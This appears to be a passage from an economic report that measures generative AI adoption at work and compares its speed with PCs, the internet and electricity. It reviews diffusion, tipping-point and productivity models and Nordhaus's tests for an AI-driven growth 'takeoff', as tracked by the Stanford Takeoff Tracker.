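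Editing is the clearest example. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of use in the OpenAI data but 0.1% in the survey. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which the database lists this task. For other workers, editing is part of a larger task, such as drafting a contract. Researchers who use chat logs to estimate which occupations use AI will therefore assign much of the editing to the wrong occupations.

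Across 332 task categories, the correlation between the survey and the chat data is 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The companies' data also correlate weakly with each other, from 0.08 to 0.38. The ten largest categories make up 46% to 61% of use in the chat data, compared with 22% in the survey.

The survey has errors too. Its figure of 0.1% for editing as a share of AI use at work must be far too low, and workers could choose only from the ten tasks on their screens. Earlier rounds of the same survey asked about basic activities and found that writing was the most common use, in line with the OpenAI data. Chat logs therefore show reasonably well what people ask AI to do, but they are a poor guide to whose jobs it affects. Grouping the tasks into 37 broader categories raises the correlation to 0.54 for both OpenAI and Anthropic,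 but only to 0.21 for Microsoft. This suggests that how similar tasks are sorted explains part of the disagreement, and differences between the companies' users may explain some of the rest.

### One workforce, three adoption rates

A hypothetical town has 1,000 workers and 20 firms. One firm employs 620 people and the other 19 employ 20 each. Only the large firm and one small firm have adopted AI, though some workers at the other firms use it on their own phones. Everyone works 40 hours a week.

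| Group | Workers | Weekly hours with AI, each | Total hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Weekly users | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| People who use AI a few times a year, but not this week | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-users | 500 | 0 | 0 |

By Gallup's broadest definition, 500 of the 1,000 workers use AI, so the adoption rate is 50%. Two of the 20 firms use it, a rate of 10%. The town's workers spend 1,600 of their 40,000 hours using AI, or 4%. All three rates are correct. Weighting the firms by number of employees would give a fourth rate, 64%, because the two adopters employ 640 people.

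The rates can also change at different speeds. Suppose that a year later the 150 weekly users are using AI every day, for 10 hours a week each. AI's share of working hours rises from 4% to 6.25%, an increase of more than half. The share of workers who use AI is still 50% and the share of firms is still 10%, so anyone who followed only those two rates would conclude that adoption had stalled.

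## Is the speed of adoption a break with the past?

Generative AI reached about 44% of American workers in a third of the time that personal computers (PCs) took, according to Harvard University's tracker. That comparison depends on the start date chosen for each technology and on what counts as use. New technologies were also spreading faster and faster long before AI, so the speed of AI adoption may not be a break with the past.

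### Generative AI, PCs and the internet

The claim updates a comparison in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). In October 1984, the US government's Current Population Survey asked workers "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" and also asked about computers at home. It repeated these questions five times by 2003 and added one about the internet in 2001. Bick and colleagues worded their questions similarly, so the answers are roughly comparable. For the internet's first years, they used estimates from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which cover people of all ages.

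They measured each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product. For computers this was the IBM PC, released in August 1981, and for generative AI it was ChatGPT, released in November 2022. For the internet they counted from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation closed its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic.

| Technology | Years since start | Share of all adults using it | Share using it at work | Share using it outside work |
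|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 2 | 40% | 27% | 34% |
| Computers | 3 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Internet | 2 | 20% | Not measured | Not measured |

Generative AI's early lead over computers came almost entirely from use outside work. At work, Bick and colleagues originally found that it had spread about as fast as the PC. The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the estimate of overall adoption in late 2024 from 40% to 45% and says that adoption at work was faster than the PC's. Any early lead at work was therefore small enough to depend on which version of the estimates is used.

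Later surveys show more clearly that generative AI has spread faster at work than computers did. In the tracker, about 44% of workers used generative AI by May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, though the share fell to 40.5% by August. If computers took three times as long, they reached 44% after about ten and a half years, in early 1992. That date could easily be wrong by a year, because the government asked about computers in 1989 and 1993 but not in between.

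### Do other start dates change the result?

Bick and colleagues chose their start dates partly by asking ChatGPT for each technology's first mass-market product. They also used a sales criterion. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the research, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the IBM PC was the first computer to sell more than a million units, and ChatGPT was the first generative AI product to eventually sell a million subscriptions. This criterion measures adoption from the release of a product already known to have succeeded, and ignores the years in which earlier products found few buyers.

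Both technologies had such years. The Apple II and two other popular home computers came out in 1977. OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, to software developers in June 2020. The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 44% of workers, counting from each starting point to early 1992 for computers and to May 2026 for AI.

| Start for computers | Start for AI | Years for computers | Years for AI | How many times as fast AI was |
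|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC, 1981 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Apple II, 1977 | GPT-3, 2020 | 14.7 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Apple II, 1977 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 14.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | GPT-3, 2020 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 1.8 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparisons, because each pairs products at a similar stage. The last row compares a model that only developers could use at first with a computer that businesses bought in huge numbers. AI still spread faster in that row, so its lead over the PC at work doesn't depend on the choice of start date.

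Generative AI's lead over the internet is less secure. Internet use took seven years from 1995 to reach 60% of the population. Generative AI reached about 61% of adults under 65 in under four years from ChatGPT's release, or a little over six years from GPT-3's. By the longer count, AI was barely ahead. The internet figure also includes children and retired people, who probably used it less than working-age adults did, so the real gap may be even smaller. But one could also count the internet's growth from 1993, when the Mosaic browser made the web much easier to use, which would make it nine years.

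### A free service and an expensive machine

Generative AI spread quickly partly because people had already spent decades buying computers and phones and connecting them to the internet. In the 1980s, using a computer at all depended on someone buying an expensive machine, and getting online in the 1990s took a modem and a subscription. Most people could try ChatGPT for free on a device they already owned. In 2022, about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access.

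Bick and colleagues think the lower cost probably helps explain why AI spread so much faster outside work. The lower cost also makes the speed of adoption weaker evidence of how useful AI is. People adopt a technology when its benefits exceed its costs, so a free service with modest benefits can spread as fast as an expensive machine with large ones. A better test of whether AI is unusual would compare it with other free online services, such as search engines and social networks, at the same age.

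People who used computers at work in 1984 probably also used them more heavily than workers used generative AI in late 2024. Women were more likely than men to use a computer at work in 1984 (29.6% against 23.5%) because secretaries and other office staff had adopted computers early. Many of them would have used one for much of the day. In late 2024, 14% of the people who used generative AI for work hadn't used it at all in the previous week. On days when workers did use it, about a fifth spent less than 15 minutes on it, and only about a third spent an hour or more.

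The 1984 survey didn't ask how long people spent at their computers, so nobody can compare hours directly. In August 2026, AI's share of working hours was 5.3%. If 25% of workers used computers in 1984, they would have matched that share by spending about 21% of their time on them (5.3 / 25), or about 1 hour and 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. A secretary with a word processor could easily have spent longer. Measured by hours, generative AI may be no further along in its fourth year than computers were in theirs.

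The old question was about "a computer", not specifically a PC, so a clerk at a terminal connected to a mainframe could answer yes. Offices had such terminals well before 1981. If many of the 25% were mainframe users, the PC itself spread more slowly than the comparison suggests, and AI's adoption has been faster relative to it.

### Measuring a jump in years

Being three times as fast as the PC doesn't make generative AI a discontinuity, because the earlier trend might have led people to expect that much. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a way to check. For a trend that follows a straight line, the size of a jump in years is

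(new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

Because the measure subtracts the years that passed, only progress ahead of the trend counts. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the result is zero. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. Researchers also judge whether each jump is robust, meaning that the earlier trend was regular enough to make the new value a clear departure.

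AI Impacts' historical survey found 88 jumps of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were also robust, and those 14 came from ten events. Most jumps were in features of products, such as the height of buildings or the size of ships. Thirteen of the 16 trends of this type had at least one. Among the eight trends of less common types, which include the output of whole industries and effects on society, only one had any. Even penicillin didn't cause a ten-year jump in American deaths from syphilis. An adoption rate is more like these broader measures than like a product feature, so a jump in adoption would be fairly unusual, though eight trends are too few to say how unusual.

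The method can't be applied to a new product's own user count. The formula divides by earlier progress per year, which was zero for ChatGPT because it had no users before its release. The same is true of every new product, including those that fail. AI Impacts avoids the problem by excluding any value with fewer than two earlier values.

Once a product has enough history, the formula can show whether its adoption has sped up or slowed, but not whether it spread unusually fast compared with older technologies. In August 2025, 54.6% of American adults under 65 used generative AI, ten percentage points more than a year earlier, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). By August 2026 the share had risen by another 6.2 points. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 0.6 years, so growth had slowed and adoption was about 0.4 years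 behind its own trend.

Comparing the speed of AI adoption with the past requires a measure that also exists for older technologies. One possibility is the share of working hours in which people use any kind of computer, which would show whether AI changed a trend that began decades ago. Another is how long each new technology takes to spread, ordered by date of invention. Economists have estimated something close to this for inventions going back to the eighteenth century.

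### Two centuries of adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags, the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. Their data cover 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. Records seldom show when a technology arrived, so the economists inferred the date from the shape of each country's usage curve. In their model, use grows fastest just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still steep probably adopted late. They estimated that Argentina adopted steam and motor ships in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

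The average lag was 47 years, but newer technologies had much shorter ones.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 |
| PCs | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 |

When one technology was invented ten years after another, countries adopted the later one an average of 4.3 years faster. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before digital technology.

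Comin and Hobijn note that this trend can't go on forever. If lags kept shrinking at the same rate from the internet's 8 years, they would reach zero for inventions made in about 2002 and be negative for anything newer, which is impossible. We therefore can't use a straight-line trend to predict how fast generative AI should have spread.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, fitted a percentage decline to the adoption lags of 25 technologies, which avoids the problem because the lag never reaches zero. With each later year of invention, the lag was about 0.8% shorter in Western countries and 1.1% shorter elsewhere. They also found that poorer countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them, so the early arrival of a technology such as the chatbot does not guarantee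 heavy use.

Part of the decline in adoption lags may come from the data. These studies date the internet from 1983, so records that end in 2003 can't show a lag of more than 20 years for it, though they can show one of more than 200 years for ships. Countries that adopted the internet very slowly would be missing from the records. If so, the true decline is less steep than the estimates suggest, and less of generative AI's speed is a continuation of an old trend.

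### How much of AI's speed continues the trend?

A rough estimate applies the Western decline, which Comin and Mestieri put at 0.76% a year, to the time that computers took to reach 44% of American workers. The IBM PC and ChatGPT came out about 41 years apart. If computers took 10.5 years, the trend predicts that generative AI would take

10.5 × e^(−0.0076 × 41) ≈ 7.7 years

Generative AI took 3.5 years, seven fewer than computers. The Western decline in adoption times accounts for 2.8 of those seven years, or 40%. The faster decline in the rest of the world would account for a little over half. If we count from GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT, even the Western decline accounts for nearly 60%.

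This calculation uses a trend in how soon technologies reach countries to predict how soon one reaches workers within a country. The two could change at different rates, so the percentages are only rough estimates. They suggest that generative AI spread faster than the old trend predicts, but that a large part of its lead over the PC is what one would expect of a technology that arrived four decades later.

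The same numbers give a jump in AI Impacts' sense. The formula uses logarithms for a percentage trend, so cutting the lag from 10.5 years to 3.5 equals ln(3) / 0.0076, or about 145 years of progress at the Western rate. It happened in 41 years, so the jump is about 104 years, just over the threshold for a large one. If AI's lag is measured from GPT-3, the jump is only 37 years. If lags shrink along Comin and Hobijn's straight line, by 0.43 years annually, there is no jump, because 41 years of that trend would have shortened the lag by more than 17 years, and AI shortened it by only seven.

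AI Impacts leans towards exponential trends in ambiguous cases, which would favour the larger figures. But the result can be 104 years, 37 years or nothing, depending on reasonable choices, so it would hardly count as robust.

### What would a structural-break test show?

Economists have a more formal way to check whether a trend has changed, called a structural-break test. They fit a single trend line to the whole period, then fit two separate lines to the same data, one for the years before a certain date and one for the years after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because each can follow its own part of the data. The test measures whether they fit so much better that chance is an unlikely explanation.

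The standard version for a known date calculates

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line, S₂ is the same sum with two lines, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of values that define each line, which is 2 for a straight line (a starting level and a slope). A large F means that adding the second line reduced the error much more than random variation alone would lead us to expect. If researchers choose the date by looking for the biggest bend, they need a higher F to conclude that the trend changed, since almost any uneven series has a bend somewhere.

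Comin and Mestieri asked whether the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use technology widened steadily or jumped once, around 1860. They found that a steady trend fitted better. Their comparison is simpler than a full break test, but they had two centuries of inventions, with many on each side of the possible break.

With only a few years of data after the possible break, the test has low power, meaning that it is unlikely to detect a real break. Any two points lie exactly on some line, so two years of data can't show how noisy the new trend is. Suppose that an adoption rate normally strays from its trend by about 2 percentage points from year to year, and that the old trend is known exactly. The 95% margin of error for the new slope is then about 1.8 points a year after four years and about 0.4 after ten. If growth had really sped up by one point a year, the change would be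 too small to distinguish from noise after four years but clear after ten.

Failing to find a break in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. A few years of fast adoption would not prove a break either, because adoption of any successful product is fast in the steep part of its S-curve.

A further problem with the series of adoption lags is that generative AI adds only one point to it, and single technologies have often strayed far from the trend. Comin and Mestieri's formula for all countries predicts a lag of about 32 years for the tractor and 12 for the internet, but the median country took 65 years to adopt the tractor and 7 to adopt the internet. On this evidence, a technology can spread at half or nearly twice the expected speed without any change in the trend. Generative AI reached workers about twice as fast as the Western trend predicts, so it could be another exception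 like the internet or the first sign of a new pattern. Economists would need to see how fast the next several technologies spread to tell which it is.

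## Is there a share of users at which a society changes?

Society might change only once a large enough share of people use a technology, however quickly it spreads. People call this share a tipping point or a critical mass, but they use those terms for three separate events. A technology can gain enough users to keep spreading by itself. A group can switch from one norm to another, such as whether to tell clients that AI wrote a report. And a technology can become common enough in production to raise productivity across the economy. These events can be decades apart, and they don't all depend on the number of users.

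### When does adoption sustain itself?

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers divided adopters of an innovation, from earliest to latest, into innovators, early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and laggards. According to *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Rogers thought an innovation's success depended on the innovation itself, how people heard about it, social norms, and critical mass. Critical mass is the share of adopters beyond which further spread sustains itself.

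The telephone might have needed a critical mass of users because a telephone is useless to someone who knows nobody else with one. Early owners may give up unless enough others join them. Generative AI may never have needed a critical mass in this sense, since a chatbot is useful even to someone who knows no other users. Rogers's categories don't show where a critical mass would lie. Someone is an early adopter only by comparison with the people who adopt later, so researchers can't be sure who belongs in which category until the technology has nearly finished spreading.

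Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, described the process with an equation and tested it on eleven products:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted the product, and t is time in years. p measures how readily people adopt it without influence from earlier users, and q measures how strongly earlier users influence the rest. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, the remaining eventual users adopt the product at a rate of 3% a year at first, and 22% a year (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5) once half of all eventual users have it.

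New adoptions peak after

ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(0.38/0.03) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

when F is (q − p) / 2q, or about 46%. At that point, about 11% of all eventual users are adopting the product per year. After that, earlier users still have a growing influence, but there are fewer and fewer people left to persuade.

*Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives ranges for the reported means of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. With the lowest p and the highest q, the peak comes after about 12.5 years instead of six, but the share at the peak only rises from 46% to just under 50%. The equation doesn't allow it to exceed half. The peak falls near the halfway mark because of the formula, so it isn't evidence that anything special happens to a society when half its members use something.

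The Bass model has no critical mass in Rogers's sense. With these values, imitation brings in more new users than independent decisions once F passes about 8% (p/q), but adoption also continues below that level. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, note that in the model everyone in the target market eventually adopts the product and the market's size stays fixed. They also warn that most of the data come from successful products, so the model tends to give favourable forecasts for new ones. Langrené and colleagues describe a version in which some users stop using the product. If 10% of users stopped each year, F in the example would level off at about 76%.

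An S-shaped adoption curve is weak evidence that people are imitating each other. Adoption can also follow an S-curve when people decide independently, if they differ in how much they would gain from the product and its price falls steadily.

About 61% of working-age Americans already use generative AI. In the Bass model, new adoptions peak before half of the eventual users have adopted, so by that model the peak has passed even if everyone in this group eventually uses it. The slower growth of the past year fits that. But the peak doesn't measure the technology's effects on society. The model counts only first adoptions, so it could give the same curve for the refrigerator as for a game that everyone plays once.

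### When does a norm change?

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and the second joins in. Those two are enough for the third to join, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

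Now suppose that the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, yet one produces 100 rioters and the other produces one. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. Inferring people's attitudes from what a group does is therefore risky.

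To calculate the outcome for any group, let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by step t, and let G(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = G(r(t))

If 60% have joined, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have joined at the next step. The process stops when the share no longer changes. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot when the standard deviation, which measures how much the thresholds vary, is a little below 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is a little above.

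The same could happen with a new way of working. Two offices whose staff are, on average, equally keen on AI could end up with very different habits because one lacks a few people who would be second or third to start using it. So even if each office has a tipping point, there is no reason to expect the same tipping point in every office.

Real groups may be less sensitive to exact thresholds than Granovetter's crowd. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can reduce this sensitivity. The second crowd suggests why. If anyone else had broken a window on impulse, there would have been two rioters, enough for the two people with a threshold of 2 to join, and everyone else would have followed.

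### The 25% experiment

Earlier estimates of the minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 10% to 40% of a group and came from computer models and observation. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, using 194 people recruited online and randomly assigned to ten groups of 20 to 30.

In each round, the software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, and they didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name, and varied the confederates' share of the group.

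In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the group adopted the new name each time. Where confederates made up 25% to 27%, use of the new name reached 72% to 100%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

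The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in this game was probably between the two. The result fits the researchers' model, in which people remember about a dozen recent rounds and choose the name that has paid best. The model predicts a tipping point of 24.3% for large groups. But members of the same group influence one another, so the experiment provides closer to ten independent observations than 194. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be a universal value. In their model, the tipping point is higher if people have longer memories, though it stays well below half.

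The figure may not apply to tools people use at work, for several reasons. In the game, a name helped a player only if their partner chose it too. A worker who saves time with AI benefits even if no colleague uses it, and one who gets nothing from it has little reason to start just because a quarter of the office has. The confederates never gave in, whereas many people who count as AI users try it occasionally and could easily stop. Players could switch names by simply typing a different one, but adopting a work tool can require training and an employer's permission. Anyone in a group could also be paired with anyone else, while most employees deal mainly with the same few people.

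The small size of the groups may matter less, because Centola and colleagues simulated populations of up to 100,000 and found that size had little effect on the tipping point. But the simulations kept the rules of the game, so they can't show whether a large company behaves like the game.

About 27% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2024, and 40.5% did by August 2026. This rise was substantial but nothing like the rapid conversions in the experiment, which suggests that 25% of users is not enough to tip a workforce. The 25% figure is more relevant to norms about AI, such as whether colleagues expect each other to disclose its use, because people benefit from sharing the same expectations about disclosure. To apply the figure, a researcher would have to count the people who insist on a new norm, since many users of AI may have no view about it.

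### How long did electricity take to pay off?

A technology can spread well past the point where its adoption sustains itself and still do little for productivity. Electricity is the standard example. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) restates an argument about American factories that he first made in 1990. The figures below combine data from that paper and from David and Wright.

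| Year | Electric share of factories' mechanical power |
|---|---|
| About 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. When this surge began, about 40 years after the first central power stations opened, electricity already supplied half of factories' mechanical power.

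The delay was partly due to the way factories used their first motors. Many owners kept the existing building with its overhead shafts and belts, and installed electric motors that each turned the shafting for a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, often added motors without replacing much of the old equipment. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could have lighter structures and a single floor. Managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and change one department without shutting down the whole plant. Devine (1983) reports that engineers and entrepreneurs of the time considered these improvements in organisation more important than the energy savings.

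Owners had good reason to wait, because an old factory that ran on steam or water power could still make money, and replacing it early would often have been unprofitable. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, and good conditions for investment in the 1920s then gave companies a reason to build new plants.

David also argues, from algebra, that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most after it has passed 50% of its eventual use. A simple version shows why. Suppose that a new method cuts the cost of making a product by a fraction s and accounts for a share D of output. If the old cost is 1, the average cost is 1 − sD, and productivity grows at the rate

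(s × dD/dt) / (1 − sD)

If D follows a logistic curve, it rises fastest at 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the average cost is still falling, so a given saving becomes a larger share of it. The peak comes when D is about 59% if the new method halves costs, and about 53% if it cuts them by a fifth.

In this calculation, productivity growth peaks at 50% adoption, but it is almost as fast just before that, so there is no jump at 50%. If s is tiny, the effect is tiny at every level of adoption. The formula also assumes that a factory gets the full saving as soon as it adopts the new method, which was not true of factories with group drive.

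### Was electricity the cause?

The timing alone doesn't prove that electricity caused the surge. David and Wright call a purely technological explanation inadequate. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 paper, the spread of motors that drove individual machines statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity.

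The economist Richard Langlois gives electricity less credit. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4323* (2023), he notes that productivity grew across many sectors in the 1920s and suggests that America's tolerance for new businesses displacing old ones explains this better than any specific technology. David and Wright also stress that the surge was broad, with productivity growth accelerating in 13 of 14 major manufacturing industry groups. They conclude that the acceleration had a common cause, and electricity is an obvious candidate because nearly all of these industries used it.

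Breadth fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. Better evidence is that industries which electrified more also tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital, and that this relationship strengthened during the 1920s. But the causation could partly run the other way, because industries with growing sales had more reason to build new factories, where unit drive was easiest to install.

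### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that statistics can be misleading about a new technology even while companies are using it well. To benefit from a technology such as electricity or AI, companies have to train staff, redesign their work and develop new products. These investments are often valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count them as output when companies make them, or as capital afterwards.

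Suppose a company with 100 employees makes 100 units a year. For two years, ten employees stop making units and redesign the company's work around AI. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten employees are building something useful. They then return to their old jobs, and the company makes 103 units a year. Measured productivity is now 3% higher than at the start. But the company gave up 20 units to get three more each year, a 15% return. If that return is normal for such an investment, the company's true productivity hasn't changed, because the extra units are a return on capital that the statistics leave out.

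Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and can later be too high, so a graph of the error looks roughly like a J. This differs from the delay in electrification, where the gains themselves came late. The measurement error and the delay can occur together, since a company that is redesigning its work has not yet received most of the benefits.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If an extra dollar of computer equipment raises a company's market value by much more than a dollar, they attribute the difference largely to the training and reorganisation that came with the equipment. They calculate that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. If so, official figures understated productivity growth over that period by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Most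 of the gap came from software. The effects of AI were still small, but growing.

Share prices are an unreliable basis for such estimates, because they also rise when investors are too optimistic or expect a company to face little competition. The J-curve is also easy to misuse, because weak productivity growth could mean either that companies are investing in ways the statistics miss or that the technology isn't very useful. Anyone who cites the J-curve to explain weak growth should be able to identify the training and reorganisation and say when the gains should appear.

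### Which share matters?

Generative AI use has passed several of the shares that people treat as turning points, including the 25% from the naming game and half of working-age Americans. Yet people use it for only about 5% of all working hours.

Computers had a similar gap. In 1984, about a quarter of American workers used one at work, but David's figures imply that in 1985 computers provided only about 5% of the services that businesses got from their equipment. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. When labour productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, their share of those services was probably still below 38%. Electricity's surge began at about 50%, but not every technology has to reach that level first. David warns against using the history of electricity to predict the path of computers.

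The share of working hours spent using AI is a better guide than the number of users, but it increasingly misses work that AI does alone. If an employee spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent that then does a day's work by itself, a survey of those hours records only the ten minutes. AI could therefore take over much more work while the share of hours people spend using it stayed the same or fell.

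The history of factories suggests measuring the redesign directly. Counting factories with an electric motor would have combined those using group drive with those using unit drive, although their productivity gains were very different. David got closer to the cause of those gains by tracking the motors that drove individual machines. For AI, the closest equivalent would be the share of work that organisations have redesigned around it, which could be small even if every employee used a chatbot.

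## Do economic statistics show a takeoff?

If AI were taking over much of the economy's work, national statistics should eventually show faster growth and more income going to the owners of machines and software. Economists have listed such signs and compared them with official data. Most of the signs would appear late, and economists disagree about interest rates, which ought to change early.

### Nordhaus's economic singularity

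The best-known list, of six tests, is by William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) describes a boundary in the progress of information technology and AI, beyond which improvements spread through the economy ever faster and growth rises rapidly. An earlier version with the same tests (Nordhaus, 2017) puts the singularity at growth of 20% a year. At that rate, the economy doubles in just under four years, which is close to the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

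Fast progress in computing isn't enough to cause a takeoff in economic growth. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, while economic growth stayed ordinary. Making goods also takes labour, energy and materials. If producers can't do without these inputs, the inputs eventually make up nearly all of the cost, and further progress in computing adds little to growth.

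The result therefore depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1, the larger quantity of capital exactly offsets its lower price, and capital's share of income stays the same. As capital gets cheaper, its share rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

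Suppose capital receives 40% of income and then becomes 100 times cheaper relative to labour. Its share of income rises to about 68% if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25, but falls to about 17% if the elasticity is 0.75.

In Nordhaus's model,

growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of income and h is the yearly improvement in capital's productivity. With an elasticity below 1, α shrinks towards zero and output ends up growing only as fast as the workforce. With an elasticity of exactly 1, growth settles at a steady rate. With an elasticity above 1, α approaches 1 and labour stops limiting growth. Capital then produces output, part of that output becomes new capital, and each unit of capital produces more than it did the year before, so growth keeps rising. Output in this model outgrows every exponential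 but stays finite at every date, so it never reaches a mathematical singularity.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years, and passed 20% a year around the time that capital's share of income passed 80%. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year because output was enormous, even though labour's share of it was tiny. In this model, a singularity can therefore happen without falling wages.

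### The six tests

| Test | Reasoning | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Otherwise labour continues to limit growth | Ambiguous: about 1, and the data can't show on which side |
| Rising productivity growth | A singularity consists of accelerating growth | Negative: growth in total factor productivity peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
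| Rising capital share | Capital replaces labour | Positive: up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Fast-improving capital piles up | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Computers and software replace other equipment | Positive overall, though the share of computing equipment had recently fallen |
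| Productivity gains that statistics miss | Official figures might hide an acceleration | Negative: no broad acceleration outside information technology |

The last test looks indirectly for gains that the statistics miss. If computers were improving much faster than recorded, the industries that use them would seem to get more and more output from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

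He estimated that, if the trends in the two positive tests continued, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity was "not near". The 2021 article calls this conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warning.

The evidence on productivity was the strongest part of the case, because accelerating growth is what Nordhaus meant by a singularity. The dates are much weaker evidence because they depend on capital continuing to replace labour at the rate it did before about 2015, and people who expect a takeoff expect that rate to change. The estimated elasticity of about 1 is also weak evidence, because it comes from an economy with spreadsheets and search engines, not AI agents. Nordhaus sees no reason why the elasticity should stay constant, and an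 AI system that can do a lawyer's or a programmer's work might raise it.

### How the Takeoff Tracker works

Nordhaus hoped that economists would keep a running scoreboard, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab introduced one in June 2026, called the Takeoff Tracker. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) defines takeoff as explosive economic growth driven by AI, in which capital replaces labour so well that accumulating capital alone can drive growth. This economic takeoff could start long after a takeoff in what AI can do.

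The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the information capital share. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, it drops the elasticity of substitution because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also drops productivity gains that the national accounts miss, because these are by definition absent from regular statistics, though the lab plans to add a measure of them later.

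The lab drops the ratio of capital to output because a takeoff could push it either way. The ratio might rise while companies install new equipment, then fall as each machine produces more. Nordhaus's own equations support this objection. In his model, the ratio eventually falls if economists count machines without adjusting for quality, but rises and then levels off if they adjust fully.

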